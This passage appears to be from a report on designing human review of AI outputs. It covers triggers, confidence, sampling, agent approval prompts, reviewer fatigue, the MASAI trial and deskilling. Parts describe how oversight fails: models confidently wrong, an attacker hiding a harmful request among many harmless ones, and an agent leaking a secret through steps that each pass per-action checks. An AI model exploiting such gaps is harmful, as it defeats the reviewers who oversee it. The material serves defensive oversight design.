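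If the rule recommends more reviews than the team has time for, the team should rank outputs by *r*·*c*·*M*/*T*, the expected loss avoided per minute, and work down the list until the time runs out. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes almost the same formula, because a queue ranked by *r* alone can fill up with errors that reviewers can't fix. An insurance clerk might spend her three minutes on a highly suspicious claim that depends on an ambiguous exclusion, when she could have corrected a wrong sum on another claim by looking at the invoice.

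One test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 144. Nearly all the answers selected for review were wrong, whether they were ranked by risk alone or by review value. But the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of the errors selected by risk, compared with about 102 of those selected by review value.

Despite this improvement, the review-value ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed, and in one detailed breakdown it skipped every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence. No people took part, and the main measure counted only repairs. A human reviewer can also stop an output she doesn't know how to fix, so a team should base *c* on whether she would notice the error, which may be much easier than correcting it.

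### What each trigger misses

Nobody knows *r* for a new output, so teams rely on signs that it may be wrong or that an error would be serious. The table shows how six common triggers apply to insurance claims.

| Trigger | What gets closer review | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | Claims on which the AI reports low confidence | Errors it makes with high confidence |
| Disagreement between models | Claims on which a second model gives a different answer | Errors that both models make |
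| Stakes | Claims for large sums | Small errors that add up, and claims that matter more than the sum suggests |
| Irreversibility | Decisions that are hard to undo | Harm from several steps that each look harmless or reversible |
| Novelty | Claims unlike those the AI has handled before | Errors on claims that look familiar |
| Random sample | A fixed share of the remaining claims | Most individual errors, because the sample is small |

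Uncertainty, disagreement and novelty are signs of a high *r*. Stakes and irreversibility affect *M* but don't indicate whether the output is wrong, so a queue of large claims may contain no more errors than a queue of small ones. The large claims can still be the right ones to review if an error on one costs 50 times as much as an error on a small claim.

The AI's own confidence is the easiest trigger to set up, because the team can ask for a percentage with each answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. It scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated probability of being right and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Five of the 15 scored worse than a program that guesses at random and always reports 25%.

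A model's confidence estimates can be inaccurate and still rank its outputs in a useful order. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, gave a model 87 open research problems in mathematics. On average it put its chance of success at 62%, but it solved only 10%. Still, when a solved problem was paired with an unsolved one, the model had given the solved problem the higher chance about 71% of the time. A rule to escalate anything below 50% could have let many of its failures through. A rule to escalate the lowest-ranked fifth would use only the order, so the percentages wouldn't need to be accurate.

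Other software can also score the answers. *Pinocchio* (2026) ranked a model's answers to financial questions by reliability, and the half ranked least reliable contained 83% of the errors. The published accuracy figures imply that the model got about 56% of the answers wrong, so even a perfect ranking could have put only 89% of the errors in that half. The 83% sounds far better than the invented example requires, but it is much harder to predict how well such a score would work on an AI that errs 5% of the time.

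A cut-off that works on one set of cases may fail on another. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested small AI judges that passed doubtful cases to a stronger model. In one test, the researchers had chosen the cut-off using 78 practice items that were easier than the real ones. The small judge sent only 16% of the cases to the stronger model, and accuracy was 17 points below the stronger model's. The researchers conclude that a few hundred labelled items from the actual work are needed to choose a cut-off. This is also a reason to use novelty as a trigger for closer review, since the old cut-off may be unreliable for a new kind of claim.

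Comparing the AI's answer with a second model's exposes errors that only one of them makes, but models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong.

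Suppose the AI and a second model each get 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong, including 25 that both get wrong. If they give the same wrong answer on 87% of those 25, they will disagree on about 53 outputs, which contain 28 of the AI's 50 errors. Escalating these disagreements, about 5% of all outputs, would expose 56% of the AI's errors to closer review. The other 22 errors would not be escalated because the models agree on them, and reviewers might trust them more because of that agreement.

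When models disagree, sending the case to a person is more useful than taking a majority vote. In the Colombian test, the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. A single differing answer may be the only sign of an error, but escalating every case that has one would produce a long queue.

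### When the AI is confidently wrong

If the team takes *r* from the AI's stated confidence, the basic rule fails on the errors that are hardest to spot. Suppose the AI reports 98% confidence in an output. With the earlier figures, a review would take three minutes and save an expected 1.1 minutes (0.02 × 0.55 × 100), so under the rule nobody reviews the output. If outputs like this are actually wrong 20% of the time, the expected saving is 11 minutes. Because nobody reviews these outputs, the team doesn't find out that 2% was too low and keeps making the same mistake.

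Such errors are common on some tasks. On a hard multilingual test in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), three small language models were wrong on 63% to 86% of the fifth of answers they were most confident in. Larger models make these errors too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Luis M. Sánchez (2026) gave flagship models from six leading labs finance questions whose answers lay among irrelevant files. Depending on the model, 6% to 33% of attempts ended in a wrong answer given before the search budget ran out, though the exact rates depend on how strictly the answers are graded. Sánchez reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

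Models can even be more confident when they are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six models could tell an author's age from a piece of writing. For five of them, confidence either had no relation to accuracy or was higher on wrong answers. The task is narrow, but a team that escalated those five models' least confident answers would have caught no more errors than by choosing answers at random, and with some of the models it would have caught fewer.

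Raising *M* gives partial protection. The team can escalate every refusal that could leave a family without a home if it is wrong, however confident the AI is. For everything else, the team needs its own estimate of *r*, such as the share of outputs at 95% to 100% confidence that turned out to be wrong last month. To get that estimate, somebody has to review outputs that didn't set off a trigger.

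### Sampling the outputs that nobody escalated

Suppose the team in the invented example moves one of its ten hours from the riskiest outputs to a random sample of the rest. It now reviews the riskiest 180 and a random 20 of the others, still for three minutes each. If the riskiest 200 hold 70% of the errors, the team will catch at most about two fewer errors per 1,000 outputs, and it will usually find none in the random sample.

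After 25 batches, though, the team has sampled 500 outputs. If its ranking is as good as it hoped, it will have caught five or six errors in the sample. If the riskiest 200 hold only 30% of the errors, it will have caught about 12. The team could then see that the ranking is below the 36% break-even and that it would do better to give every output a quick look. Without the sample, the team would know only about the errors it caught among the escalated outputs, and it couldn't tell from those how many it missed in the rest.

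The sample also gives an estimate of the number of errors in the unescalated outputs:

errors in the rest ≈ *N*·*e* / (*n*·*c*)

where *N* is the number of unescalated outputs per batch, *n* the number sampled, *e* the number of errors caught in the sample and *c* the catch rate. With 12 errors from 500 sampled outputs, the estimate is 820 × 12 / (500 × 0.55), or about 36 per batch. The weak point is *c*. Errors that the AI makes confidently may also look convincing to a person, so reviewers could catch fewer than 55% of them, and the true number would then be higher. Planted errors with high stated confidence can show whether this is happening.

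Reviewers shouldn't know which outputs come from the random sample. If the screen marks them as low-risk, reviewers will probably look less carefully, and the team will conclude that the unescalated outputs are safer than they are. The software should mix the sampled outputs with the escalated ones and not show why it selected each one.

### Approval prompts for AI agents

AI agents raise the same question about actions. An agent that edits files, sends messages and buys things may take hundreds of steps in a session, and its user can't consider each one, so companies that build agents have chosen which steps require a person.

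OpenAI described three levels of control for Operator, a web-browsing agent. The user must confirm actions with real-world consequences and watch the agent while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and the agent declines the riskiest tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control back to the user, who can change the details before the action goes ahead. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each use of a tool, under rules the developer sets. In its guidance, Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-defined limits.

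Two developers, Anthropic and Perplexity, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness of these systems. Microsoft argued that agents should ask people only about higher-impact or uncertain actions.

In Anthropic's data on how people use its agents, experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be better oversight than approving hundreds of actions one by one, but counts of approvals and interruptions don't show how many errors experienced or newer users catch.

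### Can escalating everything be less safe?

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) argues that a system that asks a person to review every action can be less safe than one that asks for fewer reviews, because the reviewer tires. Turan compiled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying software to a test server, and deliberately included many hard cases. Turan judged 42 of them safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 dangerous enough to block. Simple rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and every action at or above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer.

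The simulated reviewer has a capacity *C*. After *ℓ* requests, the probability that it catches a dangerous action is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

It catches every dangerous action among the first *C* requests, then its catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. Turan then varied the cut-off to find what share of actions to escalate so that the fewest dangerous ones got through. Turan counted both "in need of approval" and "block" actions as dangerous.

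| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at the best share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a model of fatigue, and Turan observed no human reviewers. Turan says the pattern follows from the assumed curve. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches the 20% floor at the 65th request, so if the system escalates everything, nearly half of the 125 actions arrive after that point. The formula also leaves out rest and assumes that a fresh reviewer never makes mistakes. Real reviewers might decline faster, more slowly or hardly at all on a varied set of requests.

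To test whether people would agree on which actions are risky, Turan again used software in place of human reviewers, having a language model play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 of the actions safe and the cautious one 45. Agreement among the three was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but this can't show how much human reviewers would disagree.

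Turan did measure how badly the risk score separated safe actions from dangerous ones. A cut-off low enough to stop every dangerous action also stopped almost every safe one. The best share is so high because the score is too poor to identify which actions to leave out. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 still receives 80 actions under the best plan, far more than it can handle reliably. The simulation therefore does not support asking for approval only rarely. It suggests that a better risk score, or a second reviewer to share the load, might help more than a different cut-off.

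A team can replace Turan's assumed curve with a measured one by planting errors early and late in a session and comparing the catch rates. If reviewers catch 60% of errors among their first 20 requests and 25% after the hundredth, the team has good reason to escalate less or shorten the sessions. An attacker could also exploit this decline by hiding a harmful request among many harmless ones.

Judging actions one at a time has another weakness, regardless of the reviewer's state. Turan gives the example of an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a public file and then uploads the file. Each step before the upload might pass a check for irreversibility, and the reviewer then sees only a routine upload. The approval prompt for the upload should therefore show what the agent has read and written since the last approval.

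### One radiologist or two

The MASAI trial tested selective escalation on a large scale in routine breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every scan. The trial randomly assigned women to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

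The AI also helped with the reading itself. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scans scored 8 to 10, they first looked at the image without further help, then turned on marks that highlighted suspicious areas.

The table combines counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

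| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The saving in work came from how radiologists were allocated. Interim results from the first 80,000 women showed 44% fewer readings, as did the full trial. The researchers counted readings but did not time them, so the saving in hours could be larger or smaller than 44%.

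Allocation can't explain the extra cancers in the same way, because no scan went to more radiologists than it would have under standard reading. Removing the second reader from 92% of scans should, if anything, have led to a few missed cancers. Lång and colleagues cite an analysis of earlier studies in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. The rise in sensitivity therefore suggests that the AI's marks, its visible risk scores or both helped radiologists read the scans.

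The risk scores complicate this division because they may have changed how radiologists divided their own attention. In the interim results, about one scan in 14 with a score of 10 contained a cancer that the radiologists found, compared with one in 1,000 among the rest. Hernström and colleagues say they showed the scores in the hope that radiologists would miss fewer cancers in high-risk scans and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. Sorting also meant that cancers were no longer rare in the high-risk list, which should help if the rare-target effect from visual search applies. The whole AI group had both the scores and the marks, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. A future trial could separate their effects by giving some radiologists the sorted lists without the marks.

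The interim results also show how well a good score can concentrate cancers in a small share of scans. The 7% of scans that went to two radiologists contained 208 of the 244 cancers found, or 85%. But this counts only the cancers that were found, and the other scans had one reader instead of two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) also included cancers diagnosed between screenings. The newest version of the software gave its top score to only 44.5% of these, compared with 93.5% of cancers found at screening. Many of the cancers diagnosed between screenings may not have been visible on the earlier scan. Even so, a team that judged the score only by the cancers found at screening would greatly overestimate the share of all cancers it flags.

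MASAI had two protections against this that most AI review lacks. Every scan still had at least one human reader, and the researchers followed the women for two years, so that many missed cancers would eventually be found. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim may never hear from the customer again, so it has to look for such errors among the claims it didn't escalate.

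## What friction costs in time, goodwill and attention

MASAI's two-year follow-up is unusually long. Most experiments on friction last about an hour, which is too short to show whether a reviewer still reads a prompt after seeing it 500 times, or whether her own judgment weakens as she works with the AI. Most of the evidence on these slower effects comes from studies of hospital alerts, computer security warnings and colonoscopy.

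### Time per case and the queue behind it

Answering before seeing the AI's answer often adds little time. It made no noticeable difference to how long radiologists took in Fogliato and colleagues' study, while physicians in Everett and colleagues' study took 9% longer and participants in Swaroop and colleagues' study took 4% longer. When Swaroop and colleagues' participants had timers on the screen, the gap grew to 34%, because those who saw the AI's answer first sped up more than those who answered first. Answering first probably adds the most time where reviewers would otherwise work faster by copying the AI's answer.

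Even a 9% increase in review time can create a backlog when reviewers have little time to spare. Suppose a claims clerk works 420 minutes a day and spends four minutes on each claim. She can finish 105 claims a day, so she keeps up if 100 arrive. If friction makes each claim take 9% longer, she can finish only 96, and after 20 working days more than 70 claims are waiting. Her manager will probably ask her to hurry. Since hurried reviewers follow more bad recommendations, adding friction without adding staff can lead to the hurry that makes friction less effective.

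### Disliking a step, abandoning it and working around it

In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. These ratings show whether people liked a design, but they don't predict how many would stop using it at work, because paid participants have a reason to finish a task they dislike.

Effort and enjoyment don't always conflict. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2026) found no trade-off between learning from a task and enjoying it. In the first of two experiments, among participants low in need for cognition, those who enjoyed the task more also learned more.

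There is less evidence on whether friction makes people abandon a system. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that consumers typically abandon systems that demand mental effort, while professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to accept them. This is plausible, but the article gives no data for it. The closest measurement comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that visitors to a chatbot website asked slightly fewer follow-up questions when they had to wait longer. Employees usually can't abandon a compulsory review step, but they may stop using an optional AI tool that comes with one.

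Workarounds are better documented. Some of the physicians Everett and colleagues studied departed from the procedure even though they knew they were in a study. In the Philadelphia drug trial, clinicians reordered the drug soon after more than 40% of the alerts meant to block it, though some may have had good medical reasons. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers supervising coding agents trusted the agent's plan as an account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests.

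A team can tolerate some dislike of the friction if reviewers catch many more errors. Usage figures show when reviewers abandon the tool, but workarounds are harder to detect because the log marks a review as complete even though it never took place.

### How people respond to repeated warnings

Hospital software has interrupted clinicians with drug alerts for decades. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since an alert may warn about a combination that the patient has taken safely for years. But a clinician who dismisses nine irrelevant alerts in a row may dismiss the tenth without reading it.

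Clinicians may behave this way because they tire of an alert over time, or because they get many alerts that often repeat information they already have. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found evidence for the second explanation. Clinicians became less likely to accept reminders as they received more of them, especially repeats for the same patient. The researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. For AI review, this suggests removing prompts that repeat a question the reviewer has already answered about the same case.

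Experiments on computer security did find that people's responses to warnings weakened over time. Vance and colleagues (2018) used brain scans and eye tracking to measure people's attention to security warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and partly recovered between days. In a second experiment, people installing apps on their phones over three weeks heeded permission warnings less and less. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline in both experiments.

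Changing how a prompt looks may get a reviewer to look at it again, but she also has to think about the output. If the prompt changes colour every week but always asks "Are you sure?", she can still click "Yes" without reading the case. Varying the question according to the case would probably be more useful, so that last week's answer doesn't fit.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to keep warnings effective. In a brain-imaging study by Jenkins and others, people were much less likely to disregard a warning that appeared at a convenient moment than one that interrupted another task. Bravo-Lillo and others found that blocking a risky action until people had attended to the warning made them two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. A review screen could apply the first finding by showing its question when the reviewer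 finishes reading a document rather than partway through.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested whether a warning works better when people have to reply to it. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. The control group followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. The group that saw a warning at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. The group that also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the other groups.

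The experiment shows that a plain warning can change decisions, so a team should test one before it demands more work from reviewers. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show that the written response did harm. Participants also left 54 of the 300 final decisions unanswered, and the researchers counted these as resisting the chatbot. A team that scored its reviewers the same way would count abandoned cases as caught errors.

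### Who gains from friction

Friction may help some reviewers more than others, as the meal experiment weakly suggested for people high in need for cognition. In a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues, 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases with the help of biased AI recommendations. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of the three forcing designs reduced the bias in people's decisions, and the failure was clearest among those low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that a biased recommendation can agree with a prejudice the reviewer already has. If so, her own answer would contain the same mistake, and making her give it before she sees the recommendation would not help. A team worried about bias should therefore test whether unaided reviewers treat similar patients from different groups alike.

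### Giving each person the right kind of support

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues tried to learn which kind of support to give each person, and when, instead of imposing the same friction on everyone. Participants read about a fictional character and chose which of two sets of exercises suited the character better. The software could offer no support, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or the AI's advice on request.

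The researchers first gave 142 people randomly chosen kinds of support. A program then used the records to estimate which kind had worked best in each situation. It considered the AI's uncertainty, what the person seemed to know and the person's need for cognition. It scored each choice by the formula

reward = (1 − *λ*)·*p* + *λ*·*d*

where *p* is 1 if the person's answer was right and *d* is 1 if she later answered a related question correctly without AI. Setting *λ* to 0 makes the program pursue accurate decisions, and setting it to 1 makes it pursue learning.

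The researchers then tested the resulting rules in two experiments, the first on 316 new people and the second on 964. In both, people made significantly more accurate decisions with the accuracy rules than when they always saw a recommendation and explanation. In the second experiment, participants low in need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone. The rules achieved this mostly by showing the AI's advice when it was right and withholding it when it was wrong.

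The method therefore depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. The researchers used a simulated AI, which was wrong in about half of the situations that the program distinguished. A real model's confidence seldom separates right answers from wrong ones so well. A team would need to test the rules with its own AI's confidence scores before expecting a similar gain.

The best rules for accuracy did not differ significantly between people with high and low need for cognition, so a team may be able to adapt support to the AI's uncertainty without testing its staff for this trait. But when advice was available on request, people low in need for cognition opened it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it. For the first group, an on-request button was often equivalent to having no AI, which protects them when the AI is wrong but deprives them of help when it is right.

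Learning was harder to improve. The learning rules did not produce significantly better unaided answers than always showing a recommendation and explanation. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more when they saw only explanations, but they also followed the AI's mistakes more often. A design that teaches reviewers may therefore let more errors through while they learn, so a team should test it in training before using it on live cases.

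### Skill loss after routine AI use

Friction that restores reviewers' independent judgment will catch fewer errors if they lose the ability to judge without AI. The most widely discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarises a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting polyps. It compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

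Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided procedures. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, averaged 0.062 per procedure before and 0.063 after, but they were too rare for the study to detect a moderate difference.

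The study doesn't establish that AI caused the drop. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking for polyps. There were more women in the first period, and women have fewer adenomas, so this difference makes the drop harder to attribute to the mix of patients. But in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of nearly three decades' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

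Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
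|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse in the last phase than in the first. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

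Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A doctor who expects software to mark polyps may look around less, then recover the habit once the software is gone. Even a temporary effect would matter for AI review, where the reviewer uses the system every day and has to notice the occasional error without help.

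A third study found no decline among doctors who worked both with and without AI. It covered 53 doctors at a Japanese hospital over three years, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Those who had detected many adenomas before the study kept improving in their unaided procedures, and those who had detected fewer stayed about the same. The study was not randomised, and three years of ordinary experience could have hidden some loss of skill. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI weakens clinicians' skills and found only the Polish study.

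Short experiments on learners more often find that people work less well on their own after using AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 354 people solved fraction problems. Those who had an AI assistant for some of the problems did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work alone. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews similar results in mathematics and programming, but also an experiment by Karny and others that found no later loss of skill. These experiments are more relevant to training new reviewers than to maintaining the skills of experienced ones, because a student who never learns a method is in a different position from a radiologist who has used one for 20 years.

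### Does regular unaided judgment preserve skill?

The argument for unaided practice is that people get worse at what they stop doing. Mitchell and colleagues trace this idea to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. As a machine does more of the work, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the machine fails.

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, turns this argument into a model for people who judge whether evidence supports a claim. In the model, people retain a rule mainly because they have applied it themselves, whether a task required them to or they doubted the AI. They doubt the AI less as they see it succeed. If someone hears that the AI's reliability is *ρ*₀, then sees *m* right answers out of *n*, her new estimate is

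(*κ*·*ρ*₀ + *m*) / (*κ* + *n*)

where *κ* is the number of observed answers that the original statement is worth to her. Suppose she hears that the AI is right 90% of the time and gives that statement the weight of 20 answers. After 100 right answers in a row, her estimate is (18 + 100) / 120, or about 98%. She now expects an error in one case out of 60 instead of one in ten, and has much less reason to check. The model therefore suggests that a warning about the AI's error rate, given once in training, will lose its force.

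Trattner has run only simulations and proposes experiments to test the theory. Earlier research gives it mixed support. In three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina, which Trattner cites, people who answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. People did learn from explanations given without a recommendation. So judgment-first review may give reviewers practice without teaching them much, unless they also find out whether they were right.

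Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, come closer to testing friction itself by varying the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when the cost was lower, and those who asked did worse once the AI was no longer available. People who put more independent effort into the puzzles while they had the AI improved more, but this result is a correlation, and people who work harder may improve faster for other reasons.

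None of these studies randomly assigned working reviewers to regular practice without AI or to no such practice, then compared their skill. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that such practice prevents a decline in skill, because its doctors did nearly half of their procedures without AI and still found fewer adenomas. If that much practice did not prevent a decline, an hour a month might not either. But practice on cases with known answers could work better, because unaided work gives doctors little feedback about the polyps they miss.

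### Rotation, practice and audits as proposals

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several ways for organisations to keep overseers capable. Reviewers would regularly do their underlying task without AI, and rotate between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. They would take compulsory breaks and share long or high-stakes oversight in shifts. Auditors would re-examine past decisions, and a reviewer who missed planted errors might get a break, a different task or more training. The recommendations come from a position paper that draws on earlier research but does not test whether they work together in AI review.

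Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewer fatigue could also affect the AI. Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve anything that reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make errors harder to notice. They present this feedback loop as a risk and do not measure it. A team can guard against it by keeping approvals out of the training data unless an audit has confirmed them.

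Reviewers who rotate between tasks every week may never become good at any of them, and unaided work takes longer. A team of ten that spends 2% of its time on practice loses a fifth of one person's working time. That may be worthwhile to preserve a skill the team depends on, but the team should measure whether the skill holds up.

### A maintenance routine

The team should measure reviewers' performance before it introduces friction, then keep taking the same measurements afterwards. The table combines measures that Mitchell and colleagues propose with others that follow from the evidence above. Each warning sign can also have a harmless cause, so the last column gives a way to check whether there is a real problem.

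| What to log | Possible sign of decay | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate on planted errors | It falls | The newer errors are harder | Give a separate group some old and new errors |
| Time per case | It falls while approvals stay constant, or stops rising for longer outputs | Reviewers have become faster | See whether the catch rate has held up |
| Disagreement with the AI | It falls | The AI has improved | Audit a random sample of outputs |
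| Requests for evidence | Reviewers open no more documents for serious cases than for minor ones | The screen already shows the evidence | Plant errors that only another document exposes |
| Accuracy without AI | It falls | The practice cases are harder | Use sets of equal difficulty |
| Bypassed, reassigned or unfinished cases | They become more common | More cases are urgent | Read a sample of them |

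Monthly checks are enough for time, disagreement and bypasses because every case adds data on them, but the catch rate needs a longer period. Detecting a fall from 45% to 25% takes about 86 planted errors in each period, according to the sample-size formula for planted errors, even if every judgment is independent. A team that plants ten a week needs about nine weeks per period, so a quarterly comparison is more realistic.

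Twice a year, each reviewer could also judge 20 old cases without AI and then see the right answers. Twenty cases are too few to rank individuals, but ten reviewers would make 200 judgments, enough to estimate the group's accuracy to within roughly six percentage points if the judgments were independent. If accuracy dropped sharply, reviewers would need training or better evidence on the screen, since more friction can't restore knowledge they have lost.

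Managers should keep these records out of individual performance reviews. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve the measure. If managers reward long review times, reviewers will leave cases open while they do something else. The team should tell reviewers what it logs and why, and that some errors are planted.

To find out whether friction still helps, the team can switch it off for a randomly chosen half of the reviewers for three months and compare the two halves on the same planted errors and correct outputs. Switching it off for individual cases would be less informative, because habits formed on the cases with friction might carry over to the others. The team should exclude actions that could do irreversible harm, or test them in a copy of the system.

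The team should remove the step if a large enough test shows no useful gain in the catch rate, or if the gain no longer justifies the lost time and spoiled outputs. The gain is less likely to justify them as the AI improves, so the team should repeat the test after a major upgrade. If reviewers dislike a step that still catches serious errors, the team should first try shortening it or using it on fewer cases.

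In the antibiotic trial, the benefit of requiring written reasons faded within a year after the requirement ended. A team that removes friction should therefore keep planting errors for at least a year to measure the catch rate, and decide in advance how far that rate may fall before it restores the step.
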